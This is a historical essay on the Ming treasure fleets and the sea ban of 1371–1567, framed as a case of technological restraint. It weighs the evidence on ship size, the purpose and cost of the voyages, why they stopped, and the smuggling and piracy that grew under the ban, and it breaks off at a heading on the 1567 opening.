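# The Ming treasure fleets and the sea ban as a case of technological restraint

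## The treasure fleets of 1405 to 1433

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, sent seven very large fleets across the South China Sea and into the Indian Ocean. Zheng He, a eunuch of the imperial household, commanded what historians call the treasure fleets. After the seventh voyage the court sent no more and let the ships decay. Mirsky writes in *China at sea* that the fleets were the first and last projection of Chinese imperial power by sea over such distances.

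Ming China could send powerful fleets across the Indian Ocean, and it stopped doing so even though no rival at sea had forced it to. People therefore cite the case when they argue about whether governments could hold back a dangerous technology, including advanced AI. Technological restraint is a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least from deploying, a technology that is within reach. Whether the Ming decision fits that definition depends on what the technology was, and popular accounts of giant ships are unreliable on that question.

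### The court and the voyages

The first Ming emperor, Hongwu, drove out China's Mongol rulers in 1368. In 1402 his son Zhu Di took the throne from a nephew after a civil war and reigned as the Yongle emperor until 1424. As a usurper, he needed recognition and servants he could trust. The ministries and the regular treasury were run by scholar-officials, civil bureaucrats who mostly won their posts by examination. According to PBS's *Ancient Chinese Explorers*, these Confucian officials disapproved of Yongle, and he turned to the palace eunuchs, castrated men who served in the emperor's household and owed their position to him. One of them was Zheng He, who came from a Muslim family in Yunnan, in the southwest. Ming troops captured him there as a boy, and he later fought for Zhu Di in the civil war. Civil officials had generally led overseas missions under Hongwu, according to Wade's *The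 Zheng He Voyages* (2004), but Yongle gave these missions to eunuchs.

Hongwu first issued the sea ban (*haijin*), a series of laws against private overseas trade, in 1371. While it was in force, the only legal foreign trade was the tribute trade, in which a foreign ruler sent envoys with local products and acknowledged the emperor as his superior. In return, the court gave the envoys gifts and let them trade within limits it set. The ban began thirty-four years before the first treasure fleet, so ending the fleets cannot have caused it.

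The first three voyages (1405–07, 1407–09 and 1409–11) went by way of Champa (in what is now Vietnam), Java, Sumatra and the Strait of Malacca to Calicut on the southwest coast of India. The fourth (1412–15) went on to Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. On the fifth (1416–19), sixth (1421–22) and seventh (1431–33), Chinese ships reached Arabia and East Africa. On the last two, only detached squadrons went that far, while the main fleet stopped at Calicut or Hormuz. Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* (2026) puts the western limit at the Red Sea and the East African shore. Yongle ordered six of the voyages and his grandson, the Xuande emperor, ordered the seventh. Historians still argue over some of the dates, and most do not count an eighth mission, in 1424. A chronicler at the court of Yemen, writing in 1439–40, noted Chinese arrivals in 1419, 1423 and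 1432, which confirms that the fleets went roughly where the Chinese records place them.

The usual figures for the first fleet are about 27,800 men and 255 ships, of which 62 were treasure ships, the largest class. The number of men is more certain. Wade gives 27,000 to 30,000 for the largest missions, and cites one breakdown in which 26,800 of the 27,400 people on board were soldiers, sailors and clerks. His range for ships is much wider, from 50 to 250. Some writers have added the 62 to the 255 to get 317, but the historian Edward Dreyer thinks this counts the treasure ships twice. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) still gives "over 300" for a typical voyage. No ship numbers survive for the fifth and sixth voyages, and the inscriptions that Zheng He and his companions set up before the seventh voyage give only a rough figure of more than a hundred large ships.

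### How large were the treasure ships?

The official history of the Ming, completed in 1739, lists the treasure ships as 44 *zhang* long and 18 wide. A *zhang* is ten *chi*, or Chinese feet, and the length of the *chi* varied by region and trade. *Zheng He: An Investigation into the Plausibility of 450-ft Treasure Ships* (Church 2005) converts the figures to 447 by 183 feet (136 by 56 metres). *Fir and Empire* (Miller 2020), a history of China's timber, reports a range of 117 to 134 metres for the length. Either way, these would be the largest wooden ships ever built.

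One objection to the ships' recorded dimensions concerns their source. The original accounts by men who sailed with Zheng He seem to have contained no dimensions. The figures appear in a 1597 novel by Luo Maodeng, in which a divine carpenter helps at the shipyard. Witt (2015), in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, an annotated bibliography of work on the novel, lists several scholars who think the official historians took their numbers from it, directly or indirectly. She thinks that Luo, writing when the sea ban had made most maritime knowledge theoretical, probably chose his proportions for their symbolism. A Ming edition of one of the travellers' accounts does give the dimensions, in a passage of thirty-two characters, but this answers the objection only if the passage is older than the novel.

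The engineering evidence against the giant ships is stronger than the textual evidence. Xin Yuan'ou, a shipbuilding engineer in Shanghai, calculated that a hull of the recorded size would displace 15,000 to 20,000 tons, while the practical limit for a wooden ocean-going ship is about 7,000. He estimated that each ship would need a crew of 8,000, so sixty-two of them would have needed almost half a million men. The whole first fleet had 27,800. Gong Zhen, who went on the seventh voyage, wrote that it took 200 to 300 men to handle one of the ships.

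Archaeology has not settled how large the treasure ships were. At the Nanjing shipyard where they are thought to have been built, the largest surviving basin is 421 metres long, which is long enough for any proposed size of ship, but it is at most 41 metres wide, too narrow for a ship 56 metres broad. This is strong evidence but not proof, because only three of about thirteen basins survive. The yard also yielded an 11-metre rudderpost. Chinese archaeologists once inferred from it a ship of about 150 metres or more, using the proportions of steel ships with engines. Church compared the post with a medieval wreck from the port of Quanzhou and estimated a length of about 46 metres.

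Church concludes that the treasure ships were more likely 60 to 76 metres long, and recent scholarship tends to agree. Respess (2024), in *Global Ships*, calls the recorded sizes "impossibly large" and reads them as rhetoric. The tomb inscription of Hong Bao, another eunuch commander, mentions a ship of 5,000 *liao*, a traditional unit of ship size. One modern reconstruction makes this ship 71 metres long, near the upper end of Church's range, and 14 metres broad, with a displacement of a little over 2,700 tons. The ship in the official history would have been almost twice as long and four times as broad, and on Xin's figures between five and seven times as heavy. Even the smaller ship was extraordinarily long. Columbus's flagship measured 26 metres, just over a third of its length, and European ships, according to Miller, reached 61 metres only in the Napoleonic Wars.

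The smaller estimates are very probably right, but they barely weaken the case, because a fleet of 70-metre ships carrying 27,000 men could still have done everything the records attribute to the treasure fleets.

### What the fleets were for

The official history gives a plausible reason for the voyages, that Yongle wanted to display his soldiers abroad and show that China was rich and strong. Wade writes that the missions were also meant to lend legitimacy to an emperor who had usurped his throne, bring every known state to visible submission, and collect treasures for the court. They did well at securing submission, at least for a time. The naval historian Lo Jung-pang, whose book on the early Ming navy Elleman introduces in *Editor's Preface*, estimated that almost forty states entered China's political orbit. Some rulers came to the capital in person with their households.

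Historians disagree about how much force lay behind the voyages. Western readers know about them largely because of Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who turned to the history of Chinese science and described them in a 1971 volume. *China, the West, and World History in Joseph Needham's Science and Civilisation* (Finlay, 2000) traces his account into the world histories of Fernand Braudel, William McNeill, David Landes and many others. Needham held that the main purpose of the voyages was "protoscientific", the gathering of rare materials and knowledge, and that this purpose grew stronger with each expedition. In his view, trade was incidental, and the troops had ceremonial duties, as befitted "a navy paying friendly visits to foreign ports", and mattered less than the astronomers, physicians and naturalists on board.

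Finlay finds Needham's account badly skewed because it leaves out the emperor. *The Ming Voyages*, in Wilson Quarterly, summarises his argument. Yongle had won power in a civil war, led campaigns against the Mongols himself, and in 1406, with the first fleet still at sea, sent more than 200,000 men to invade Vietnam. Given this record, the 26,000 soldiers he paid for were "an expeditionary force for executing the emperor's will" rather than a ceremonial escort. On this reading, the voyages were mostly peaceful because few rulers were willing to fight them. Trade also mattered, in Finlay's view, because Yongle meant to use its profits to dominate Southeast Asia.

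The fighting at Palembang in 1407 is hard to reconcile with a view of the voyages as friendly visits. Chen Zuyi, a Chinese strongman, had taken control of this port on Sumatra, which had a large population of Chinese from Guangdong and Fujian. Zheng He fought him on the way home from the first voyage. The fleet reported killing 5,000 people, burning ten ships and capturing seven, and took Chen to Nanjing, where the court had him executed. Later that year the court recognised Palembang as a "pacification superintendency", a status it commonly gave to non-Chinese polities on its borders, and appointed Shi Jinqing to run it. Wade thinks Zheng He probably picked Shi, and calls Palembang a Chinese colony.

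This is the victors' account, including its description of Chen as a pirate and its claim that he feigned surrender while planning an attack. Even if all of it is true and the fleet was suppressing piracy, it also destroyed a force of thousands and changed the government of a port on the main route between China and India, leaving a client in charge.

This was not an isolated case. Also in 1407, a local force in Java killed 170 of Zheng He's men, and Yongle demanded 60,000 *liang* of gold (about 2.2 tonnes) in compensation, with a reminder of what had just happened to Vietnam. In 1411 Zheng He stormed a royal city in Sri Lanka and carried off the king and his family. In 1415 he captured a contender in a civil war in Samudera, in northern Sumatra. Wade calls this "gunboat diplomacy", and goes further in calling it "proto maritime colonialism", by which he means control of ports and sea lanes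 without the control of territory that later empires sought. Xu Zuyuan, a Chinese vice-minister, took the opposite view in 2004, saying that Zheng He had occupied no land and established no fortress. Wade can agree about the land, but he would answer the claim about fortresses by pointing to the depots that the fleets kept at Malacca and near Samudera, which were garrisons as well as treasuries.

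The case for armed diplomacy seems secure because it rests on the court's own annals. The case for colonialism is weaker. Wade infers that Ming control of regional trade lasted into the 1440s from one entry in those annals, about three Javanese traders whom the Ming had captured. He also cites Luo Maodeng's novel for massacres on the Arabian coast, but the novel is no more an authority on these than on the length of the ships.

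### What the Ming could do that others could not

Blussé (2017), in *Oceanus Resartus; or, Is Chinese Maritime History Coming of Age?*, observes that the fleets sailed with the seasonal monsoon winds and mostly kept to coastal routes that Southeast Asian, Indian, Arab and Persian sailors had opened long before. They were not a breakthrough in navigation, and he thinks it a mistake to compare them to the Iberian voyages into unknown oceans. Elleman likewise says the sea route Zheng He followed existed years, if not decades, before him. Many of the navigators were not Chinese.

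The ships also came from a long shipbuilding tradition. Chinese builders had been using watertight bulkheads for some nine centuries. Kublai Khan, the Mongol emperor of China, had sent around 4,000 ships against Japan in 1281, and Miller notes that the biggest ships of his day were already about 200 feet long. He sees the treasure ships as continuing a three-century-old trend.

The logistics of the voyages impress Blussé, and the numbers support his view. Miller counts orders for 2,868 ships in the court's annals for Yongle's reign, including 1,180 in a single edict of 1405. Not all were for Zheng He, since the invasion of Vietnam also needed ships. Wade compares the voyages with those of the Dutch East India Company, which sent 181 ships to Asia between 1602 and 1620 with an average of 111 to 162 people in each, or roughly 20,000 to 29,000 people in total. Zheng He took about as many people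 on one voyage, and the court went on to send six more voyages of that scale.

The Ming therefore gave up an organisational and financial capability. The court could requisition ships by the hundred, man them with an army, supply that army through depots thousands of kilometres from home, and keep it abroad for about two years. Merchants and pilots all around the Indian Ocean knew the route and had the skill to sail it, and they kept that knowledge and skill after 1433.

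## Why the court stopped the voyages

The court stopped the voyages three times, in 1421, 1424 and 1435, and started them again after the first two. An explanation of why the voyages finally ended therefore also has to fit the two restarts.

### Three stops and two restarts

Workmen finished the great halls of Yongle's new palace in Beijing around the end of 1420. About four months later, lightning set fire to three of them. Yongle saw the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited his officials to criticise his government. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, traces the dispute through the court's annals. Many officials attacked the voyages, arguing that tributary activities "actually exhaust the middle kingdom". Yongle yielded, suspending the voyages and forbidding the building of new sea-going ships. Four days later the fire went out, and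 the critics felt vindicated.

The suspension had little immediate effect. Yongle had ordered the sixth voyage before the fire, and its ships did not return until 1422. He jailed Li Shimian, who had led the criticism. Early in 1424 he sent Zheng He abroad again, on a minor mission (probably to Palembang) that most historians do not count among the seven voyages.

Yongle died that summer on campaign against the Mongols. His son, the Hongxi emperor, had won the succession with the officials' support over a brother whom the army preferred. Hongxi ended the voyages in his accession edict. According to a University of Delaware lesson outline, he hoped to lighten the taxes that had paid for the campaigns, the fleets and the move of the capital. In February 1425 he put Zheng He in charge of guarding Nanjing, according to the official history as quoted in *鄭和*, the Chinese Text Project's entry on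 the admiral. Hongxi died three months later.

His son, the Xuande emperor, was more like Yongle. In 1430 he ordered a seventh voyage to announce his reign abroad and urge distant peoples to follow the way of Heaven. The fleet left early in 1431 and returned in 1433. Zheng He died around then, probably on the way home. Xuande may well have meant to send another fleet. When the ships came back, the court ordered 443,500 pieces of porcelain from the kilns at Raozhou, nearly three times what the official workshops normally supplied in a year. Siu thinks this was cargo for the next voyage, but that is a guess, since the palace also used a great deal of porcelain.

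Xuande died in January 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old, the Zhengtong emperor. Senior officials governed in the boy's name and dismantled the enterprise. They cancelled most official manufacture and purchase of silk, porcelain and ironware, and recalled the eunuchs who supervised it. That spring they abolished the post of commandant of sea-going vessels, and in the autumn they dismissed its troops. Foreign envoys who would once have sailed home on Chinese ships now got passage only as far as Malacca. When a delegation of hundreds arrived, only the envoy and a few companions could go on to the capital.

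Zhengtong himself may have wanted to reverse this. In 1439 he ordered a ship for an envoy from Bengal. He later sent missions to Champa and Sumatra, and in 1446 he proposed to punish a high official for keeping envoys from Ryukyu waiting for a ship. Siu reads these as steps towards a revival, but they were small, and in 1449 the Mongols captured him in battle. The last known attempt came under the Chenghua emperor (reigned 1465 to 1487), who asked about the old voyages but met so much resistance that nothing came of it.

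### The cost, and who bore it

Yongle spent more than he could afford. While the fleets sailed, he built a capital, restored the Grand Canal that linked it to the south, occupied Vietnam and led five campaigns against the Mongols. The government printed paper money to pay its bills. In 1397 a tael of silver (about 38 grams) was worth five *guan* in paper money, and by 1426 it was worth 400. One of the rival explanations that Blussé collects is the cost of controlling floods on the Yangzi and Yellow rivers.

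Officials wanted savings because the treasury was empty, but the fleets took a fairly small share of the budget. Fear was probably part of the reason officials singled them out. According to *Yongle era*, an encyclopedia article, Yongle had a junior secretary named Xiao Yi executed for answering his 1421 call for criticism with an attack on the decision to build the capital in the north. The voyages were safer to criticize, and an emperor could give them up without abandoning a city he had just built.

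Xuande's decisions are also hard to explain by cost alone. In 1427 he gave up Vietnam. According to *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of Yongle, Xuande had concluded that holding the province was not worth the enormous cost. Yet three years later he paid for a treasure fleet, so he evidently did not think the voyages were too expensive to continue.

Siu goes further and argues that the voyages made money. His figures come from pepper. Ma Huan, who sailed with Zheng He, recorded that one tael of silver bought 80 catties of it in Cochin, 100 in Sumatra and 200 in Calicut (a catty was about 0.6 kilograms). A thousand catties therefore cost the fleet between 5 and 12.5 taels. At home the court paid salaries partly in pepper, and from 1434 it valued each catty at 100 *guan*. A thousand catties thus settled 100,000 *guan* of pay, worth 100 taels at the exchange rate of 1436. Siu divides the gain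 by the purchase price:

- at the dearest price, (100 − 12.5) / 12.5 = 700 percent
- at the cheapest price, (100 − 5) / 5 = 1,900 percent

These percentages count only the price of the pepper and leave out the ships, wages, food and gifts to foreign rulers, which were nearly everything that made the voyages expensive. The income is partly notional too, because officials had to accept the pepper as pay, at a rate the court set, in place of paper money that the court could print. Still, the quantities were large. Siu lists a government stock of 3 million catties in 1436, which at his prices had cost between 15,000 and 37,500 taels and could settle at most 300,000 taels' worth of pay. Siu does not have a proper account of the fleets' running costs, which would be needed to know whether sums like these kept 27,000 men at sea for two years.

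He is more convincing on who controlled the money. Yongle's eunuchs drew funds and goods for the voyages from the treasuries, and what they brought home went into stores that eunuchs supervised. The officials had to fund the voyages but could not use the proceeds, so a voyage could enrich the emperor while the ministries got nothing back. The officials' conduct after Xuande's death fits this well. They audited the palace, took over the treasuries, made the eunuchs hand over their overseas goods, and in 1436 put the emperor on a fixed allowance, 15 percent of the empire's tax grain converted into silver.

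By 1436 the officials controlled both the treasuries and the emperor, so if the fleets were very profitable, they could have sent one and kept the income. They may have chosen not to because they wanted to leave nothing that the next strong emperor could use to raid the treasury, which is roughly Siu's view. It seems at least as likely that they did not believe the fleets made money after the cost of ships and wages.

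### Officials and eunuchs

Many accounts present the end of the voyages as a victory of the scholar-officials over the palace eunuchs, and the dates up to 1435 fit this view. Hongxi owed the officials his throne and stopped the voyages. Xuande depended on them less and sent a fleet. Zhengtong was a child under their control, and the voyages stopped again. Even the suspension of 1421 came when Yongle had asked for criticism and could not easily ignore all of it.

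The usual example of the officials' resistance is Xia Yuanji, who ran the empire's finances for three decades and strongly opposed the voyages. Yongle imprisoned him, and he was released only after Yongle's death. *The Yongle Emperor's Legacy*, a popular history, places his arrest just before Yongle's third Mongol campaign, when the emperor also drove his minister of war to suicide. The quarrel was very likely about that campaign and how to supply it, and probably not about the voyages. Xuande ordered the seventh voyage in 1430, soon after Xia died, which Siu takes as a sign of how much his opposition had mattered. Xia disliked expensive projects in general, which is enough to explain his opposition without a feud with the eunuchs.

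The rivalry between eunuchs and officials explains less after 1435. The eunuch Wang Zhen dominated the Zhengtong emperor's court in the 1440s, and eunuchs were powerful again under the Chenghua emperor, yet neither emperor sent a treasure fleet. A sponsor at court was no longer enough, because anyone who wanted a voyage would also have had to rebuild the fleet, its command and its stock of export goods, and get the money from officials who now guarded it.

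### The northern frontier

*Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019) presents the Ming as a continental power that worried about the northern steppe and neglected its coast. This may well be true of the dynasty as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the voyages happened and stopped when they did. Yongle sent six fleets even though he moved the capital towards the Mongols and campaigned against them in person. Hongxi, who stopped the voyages in 1424, was planning to move the capital back south to Nanjing.

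The war in Vietnam is no better an explanation. The fighting lasted through most of Yongle's reign, yet his fleets kept sailing. *Perpetual Happiness* counts about thirty-one resistance leaders between 1415 and 1424 alone. When officials ended the voyages in 1435, the war had been over for about eight years, which should have left more money for ships.

The Grand Canal did more harm to the navy than to the voyages. Grain for the north had once gone by sea, which gave the state a regular reason to keep seagoing ships and skilled crews. By 1415, the restored canal was carrying most of this grain. Three treasure fleets sailed after that date, so the canal cannot have made the voyages impossible. Once the voyages ended, though, the ships had little other work to justify their upkeep. In the 1430s, officials gave up the sea route for grain and, Siu finds, moved the marines to river transport.

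The capture of the Zhengtong emperor in 1449 came sixteen years after the last fleet returned and fourteen years after the officials abolished its command, so it cannot have caused the voyages to end. It can explain only why later governments did not resume them. It probably mattered a good deal there, because it removed an emperor who had shown some interest in overseas contacts and gave the officials an excellent reason to refuse money for anything except the northern border.

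### What became of the ships

The evidence suggests that the Ming dismantled their fleet gradually, although a popular story says they burned it. After 1435 officials had sea-going vessels broken up or converted into "fast boats", which could not sail the deep sea but which they argued were better against pirates. Siu takes this as a general policy, but the entry he relies on concerns only the province of Zhejiang. Macmillan's *Zheng He’s Voyages*, a textbook account, states that the remaining ships with three or more masts were used for lumber after 1474, four decades after the last voyage. Neither account mentions a burning, and a dockyard would probably have reused so much good timber. Hongxi cannot have burned the fleet in 1424, because Xuande would then have had little to send out in 1431. The story may come from confusion with the tale of the burned records.

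The shipyards lost their largest customer when the court suspended the voyages in 1421. *Perpetual Happiness* puts their output between 1403 and 1419 at 2,149 sea-going ships, somewhat fewer than Miller's count of the orders, and the court bought nothing on that scale after the suspension. Shipbuilders still knew how to build for the sea, and in 1447 the court could still have a vessel built for envoys from Java, but it no longer had a standing organisation that could assemble a treasure fleet.

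The damage went well beyond the treasure ships. In *The decline of the early Ming navy*, Lo (1958) rightly studied the navy as a whole. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* also describes a precipitous decline of the coastal fortifications. Merely tiring of sending gifts to Calicut would not explain why the government let its own coastal defences decay. The loss of the fleets was therefore partly deliberate and partly the result of neglect, and the two are hard to tell apart after the 1430s.

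### The missing records

Siu, like most historians, takes the story that officials destroyed the records of the voyages from Yan Congjian's *Shuyu zhouzi lu*, a 1574 compendium on foreign countries. Yan wrote about a century after the event, and no earlier version seems to be known. In Yan's account, a eunuch interested the Chenghua emperor in the voyages, and the emperor asked for Zheng He's sailing routes. Clerks at the Ministry of War searched for three days and found nothing, because Liu Daxia, a middle-ranking ministry official, had hidden the papers. Liu then told his minister that the voyages had cost hundreds of thousands in money and grain, that tens of thousands of people had died, and that the treasures brought back did not benefit the state. He added that even if the papers still existed, they should be destroyed.

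In Yan's version, Liu hides the records and recommends destroying them. The story that he burned them comes from a later work by Gu Qiyuan, from the 1610s. Liu's biography in the official history is another reason for caution, because in it he hides a different set of papers, those on Yongle's invasion of Vietnam, to stop a eunuch from starting another war. Liu may have hidden papers twice, or one story may have grown out of the other.

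In any case, Liu cannot bear all the blame for how little survives. Xu Zhenxing's *《皇明祖訓》與鄭和下西洋*, a study of the voyages and the first Ming emperor's instructions to his descendants, finds the official Ming sources almost silent on the voyages and often wrong about their dates. Court historians finished the annals of Yongle's reign in 1430, decades before Liu could have hidden anything, and evidently did not think the subject deserved much space. The sailing routes also survived, in a set of charts printed in a military handbook of the 1620s. *Perpetual Happiness* recounts that by 1909 scholars had identified 180 places on the charts between the Chinese coast and East Africa.

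### What the critics objected to

Nobody in these disputes seems to have argued that the ships were dangerous. The critics of 1421 complained that the voyages exhausted the country, and Hongxi wanted to relieve taxpayers. Liu Daxia, if Yan reports him correctly, thought the voyages were wasteful and also called them bad government that ministers had a duty to oppose. The deaths he complained of were those of the Ming's own soldiers and people. Siu writes that the officials faced a "very dangerous precedent", but the phrase is Siu's own and refers to an emperor spending without having to balance the books.

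The court did see danger at sea, but from its own subjects. In 1433, the year the last fleet came home, Xuande issued an order, translated in Wade's *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, complaining that some private seafarers had been lured into piracy. He promised informers half of an offender's property and threatened to punish officers who ignored offenses. According to Siu, the sea ban was also meant to keep firearms technology out of foreign hands. The court thus understood that it could withhold a technology because of what others might do with it, and it applied this idea to gunpowder. When its officials broke up the sea-going ships, however, they said it was because smaller boats were more useful.

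## The ban on private seafaring, 1371 to 1567

The sea ban applied to private ships. It lasted more than a century longer than the emperor's treasure fleets, which officials broke up in the 1430s.

### What the ban covered

In 1371 Hongwu ordered the commander in Zhejiang to "continue prohibiting the coastal residents from privately sailing the sea" (Siu's translation). The word "continue" suggests some earlier restriction, although this is the first order on record. Siu counts at least sixty-one orders up to 1567 that restated or clarified the ban, about one every three years, so people were probably not obeying it.

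The court extended the ban gradually. In 1381 Hongwu ordered his general Tang He to watch the coasts of Zhejiang and Fujian, according to *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay*. In 1384 he banned coastal fishing, citing piracy. His legal code prohibited the export of farm cattle, horses, weapons, coins, cloth and silk, and in 1390 he added gold and silver. In 1394 he targeted the smugglers' customers by outlawing the sale and use of foreign goods, but this rule evidently lapsed, since Siu finds that people could sell such goods for nearly the whole dynasty. In 1404 Yongle banned private individuals from owning or building sea-going ships.

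The penalties were severe on paper. Under the code, anyone who went abroad and passed information to foreigners faced death. In *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, a review of recent scholarship, Zurndorfer (2016) reports that unauthorised travel, foreign trade and building ocean-going junks could all bring execution for the offender and banishment for the offender's family.

Some seafaring remained legal, at least at times. The code allowed shipping along the coast between Chinese ports, and from 1437 people could fish at sea again. Both gave smugglers an excuse for being at sea. The term *haijin* dates only from 1521, when a minister used it in a memorial to the throne. Officials had previously written of a ban on "contacting foreign barbarians", which describes the early policy better because Hongwu worried about whom his subjects met as well as where they sailed.

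### The ban and the state's own trade

Most historians have attributed the ban to security, diplomacy or a Confucian dislike of commerce. Siu accepts that security and diplomacy mattered but argues that the ban also served to make money. With private merchants shut out, the court could set its own price for the pepper it brought home. Yongle's conduct fits this argument well, since he restricted private voyages while sponsoring his own. He renewed the ban when he took the throne in 1402 and outlawed private sea-going ships the year before his first treasure fleet sailed.

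Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, finds further evidence in the fishing ban. In 1431 the government of Zhejiang asked the court to let coastal people fish. Xuande, who according to Siu was planning a voyage, refused. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court agreed to the same proposal from South Zhili, the region around Nanjing. Siu argues that the court agreed because it no longer had a state trade to protect.

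Siu's argument rests on two decisions about two different regions, and the dates don't fit it neatly. By Siu's own dates, the seventh voyage had set out some months before Xuande's refusal, so Xuande was no longer planning a voyage when he refused (unless he already had an eighth in mind). Siu's list of decrees includes a 1435 order against fishing, issued after officials had begun to dismantle the fleets. Hongwu had also banned fishing, before the treasure fleets existed. Siu is probably right that the state's trade gave Yongle and Xuande a reason to keep the ban strict, but that trade cannot be the main reason later emperors kept it for another 130 years.

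### Smugglers and their official friends

Private trade grew once the state fleets stopped. The court began to uncover gangs of smugglers in the late 1430s, and Siu finds that most of the cases it punished between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. These cases are a poor sample of smuggling, since the court may have been more interested in prosecuting a corrupt officer than a fisherman. But Ch'oe Pu, a Korean whose ship was wrecked on the Chinese coast, wrote of merchants who regularly went abroad and sold foreign goods in public, so the local authorities almost certainly knew about the trade.

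In late 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang brought more than three hundred ships against Guangzhou and besieged the city for months. The court responded to the disorder with new bans in 1459 and 1460. But the coastal governments wanted trade and gradually got some of it approved. Siu dates the legalisation of coastal shipping to 1452 in Fujian and 1472 in Zhejiang, although the code had apparently allowed it all along. Between the 1490s and the 1510s officials in Guangdong persuaded the court to admit foreign merchants. As a result, according to Nakajima, foreign ships with no connection to the tribute trade could do business in the Pearl River estuary, near Guangzhou, in the early 1500s, while the merchants of Zhangzhou Bay, in Fujian, had to smuggle.

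### The two-mast rule

The mast decree that Zurndorfer dates is a 1525 injunction by the Ministry of Justice against two-masted ships. A ban on fishing boats followed in 1551. Popular histories often claim that the Ming had already made it a capital offence by 1500 to build a ship with more than two masts. Siu cites a regulation of 1500, but as one of several that confirmed the right of coastal people to fish and to carry goods along the shore. It did not close the sea, whatever limits it may have set on the size of ships. Macmillan reports that the last big state ships were scrapped after 1474, but this imposed no rule on private builders.

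The 1525 injunction, issued ninety-two years after the last treasure fleet returned, was part of the policing of private trade and did not stop the state from building warships. Masts were sensible to regulate because a patrol can count them from a distance but cannot see where a ship is going. The court also had a recent reason for alarm. In 1523 two rival Japanese noble houses had sent tribute delegations to Ningbo at the same time, and their dispute turned violent.

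Zurndorfer surmises that influential officials from the southeast coast secured the measures of 1525 and 1551 because they had the most to lose from a grasping state. If so, the patrons of smuggling preferred a ban they could evade to a legal trade that the government could tax. This is a guess, but it would help explain why a widely broken law lasted so long.

### Zhu Wan's campaign

The most serious attempt to enforce the ban began in July 1547, when the court put Zhu Wan in charge of Zhejiang and of the coastal defence of both Zhejiang and Fujian. He was an experienced official who had earlier helped to pacify tribesmen in Sichuan. The main account of what followed, his biography in the official history of the Ming, is sympathetic to him. It is translated in *Biography of Zhu Wan* (2022).

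By their account, the coastal forces had only one or two of every ten warships left. Smuggling centred on Shuangyu, an island harbour off Ningbo, where Chinese merchants traded with Japanese and Portuguese. Powerful families in Fujian protected the smugglers and sometimes intermarried with them. These families also built large two-masted ships, which they called ferries and filled with contraband, and no officer dared to ask questions. This was some twenty years after the injunction.

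The biography also explains how trade turned into violence. Buyers on shore took goods on credit and did not pay. The smugglers could not sue because the ban had made their trade illegal, so they raided. The buyers then pressed local commanders to attack the smugglers as pirates, but secretly warned the smugglers when an attack was coming, hoping to get more goods from them later.

Zhu abolished the ferries and organised coastal households into groups whose members answered for one another's conduct. In 1548 his forces took Shuangyu and blocked the harbour. When local notables insisted that the prisoners were innocent people whom pirates had kidnapped, he had prisoners executed on his own authority. He told the emperor that foreign pirates were easy to get rid of, Chinese pirates were harder, and Chinese pirates who wore the caps and gowns of gentlemen were the hardest of all.

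This made him enemies at court, where officials from Fujian got his powers reduced. In 1549, after a fight with Portuguese ships off southern Fujian, he executed another ninety-six captives. A censor, an official who reported misconduct, accused him of killing without authority. The court dismissed him and sent an investigator. Zhu said that even if the emperor spared him, the people of Fujian and Zhejiang would not. He took poison at the start of 1550.

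His enemies had obvious motives, but the charge was serious. The investigators reported that the dead men had been smugglers who resisted arrest, not rebels, and Zhu had killed them without waiting for the court to review their cases. But the court left his post empty rather than appoint somebody more careful, and a subordinate official dispersed the ships he had hired.

### Wang Zhi and the raids of the 1550s

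Wang Zhi, a merchant from inland Huizhou, escaped from Shuangyu, gathered the other survivors and rebuilt the business from western Japan. *The Golden Age of the Wakō* describes his turn from trade to piracy. Several of the strongest pirate leaders had also once been legitimate merchants. They had patrons on the Japanese island of Kyushu, where, according to Zurndorfer, they lived like kings.

Chinese writers called the raiders *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, but the bands also included local Chinese, Malaccans and Siamese, and later Portuguese, Spaniards and Africans. They robbed travellers, looted houses and tombs, and sold captives as slaves. The raids peaked in 1555. Two years later Hu Zongxian, the commander on the coast, lured Wang Zhi back to China with hopes of a pardon and legal trade. The court had him executed, but the raids continued into the 1560s.

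### Did the ban cause the piracy?

Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested statistically whether the ban caused the rise in piracy. They used records of pirate attacks on coastal prefectures, the districts into which provinces were divided, and treated 1550 to 1567 as the period of rigorous suppression. Attacks could have risen for many reasons, but if the ban was responsible, they should have risen most where merchants had most to sell abroad. Kung and Ma used a prefecture's suitability for silk manufacture as a stand-in for its trading potential, and found that the rise was 1.3 times greater in the more suitable prefectures. Citing their study, the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the overall number of attacks at about one a year before 1550 and about thirty a year during the suppression.

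The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Silk districts were rich, so pirates with no interest in trade would still have gone there first. Demand was also changing. New silver mines opened in Japan in the 1530s and 1540s, and by mid-century the Ming were refusing Japanese tribute missions altogether, so Japanese buyers had more to spend and no legal way to buy Chinese goods. The ban still contributed to the piracy, since rising demand would have mattered much less if trade had been legal. But the ban had existed in some form since 1371, so it can't by itself explain thirty attacks a year. According to *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, the other main factor was a shortage of circulating money.

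Kung and Ma's starting date is also a problem, because they say enforcement became rigorous in the year Zhu Wan died. His biographers wrote that after his death nobody dared to mention the sea ban and officials relaxed it, and they blamed the raids on this. The 1551 ban on fishing boats supports Kung and Ma, if anybody enforced it. Both accounts may be partly right. The destruction of Shuangyu may have led to the raids by scattering the armed merchants who had traded there, and the later weakness of the coastal forces may have let them raid freely.

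The end of the piracy is no clearer as evidence. Attacks fell away after the court legalised trade in 1567, but by then the general Qi Jiguang had recruited and drilled new troops, attacked the pirates' island bases and sent many ships armed with cannon to sea. Raiders had a better alternative in legal trade, but raiding had also become more dangerous, and annual totals of attacks probably cannot separate the two effects.

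### The opening of 1567

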